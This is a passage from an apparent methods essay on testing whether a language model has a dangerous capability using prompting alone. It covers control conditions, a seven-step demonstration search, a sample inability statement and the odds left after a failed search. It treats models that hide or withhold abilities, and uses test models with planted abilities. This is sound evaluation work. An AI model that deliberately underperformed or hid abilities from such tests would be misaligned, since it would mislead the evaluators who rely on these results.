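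The weaker model is the least reliable control, as the auditing game showed. Several reference models are better than one if each has room to improve and at least one is close to the tested model in general ability.

An invented example shows how to read the controls together. A model answers 30% of chemistry questions correctly without examples and 62% with 200 solved chemistry problems in the prompt. It scores 41% when the answers to those problems are scrambled, and 50% with 200 solved physics problems instead. A weaker model goes from 26% to 31% with the solved chemistry problems.

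About 11 of the 32 points gained could come from the format alone. The physics problems contain no chemistry but still raise the score by 20 points, so the model must already have known enough chemistry to score about 50%. The last 12 points could reflect ability the model already had or ability it learned from the chemistry examples, and the controls can't distinguish the two. The weaker model's small gain suggests that the prompt does not simply supply the answers. The evaluator should report both the 50% score without chemistry examples and the 62% score with them.

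### A search for an evaluator who can only prompt

1. Before testing, write down the score that would count as having the ability. Divide the solved problems into demonstrations, questions for choosing prompts and questions for the final score.
2. Test the model with a well-written prompt and no demonstrations. Count refusals and filtered requests separately from wrong answers, and treat a score well below guessing as a warning sign.
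3. Add demonstrations in steps, from a handful to as many as fit, with several selections and orders. Continue past a flat stretch. If the service provides log-probabilities, check whether the correct answer is becoming more likely.
4. Try prompts that might work where demonstrations fail, such as a prefill, a request to reconsider the answer, a multiple-choice version of the test and a version that looks like ordinary work.
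5. Ask harmless questions after the same demonstrations, to check that the long prompt is not damaging the model's performance.
6. Run the best prompt once on the final questions. If the score has risen, run the four controls on those questions as well.
7. Run the same search on test models with planted abilities, and on some without them. Report how many it found and how many false alarms it raised.

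The evaluator has to do the seventh step only once for each version of the search, and several institutes could share the work. Without this step, the evaluator can describe the search effort in the report but can't estimate how likely it was to succeed.

Suppose that the search fails. An inability argument could then include a statement like this one, with invented figures:

> We tested the model with up to 1,000 correct demonstrations and 12 other kinds of prompt. The best prompt scored 31% on 200 new questions (95% interval: 25% to 38%), below the 60% threshold we had set in advance for a dangerous ability. The same search found 14 of 20 abilities planted in test models. We did not fine-tune the model, so the result does not rule out abilities that fine-tuning would reveal. It also does not rule out abilities that the model withholds even when shown correct examples.

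A failed search does not show that the model lacks the ability. If the model had a 20% chance of having the ability before the search, and the same search method found 14 of 20 abilities planted in test models, a failed search would lower that chance to about 7%, or 3% to 12% allowing for the small number of test models. Even that range assumes that the real model would hide an ability in the same ways as the test models.

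Whether 7% is low enough depends on the harm the ability could cause. If it is too high, the evaluator will probably gain more from asking the developer for fine-tuning access than from writing another thousand demonstrations.
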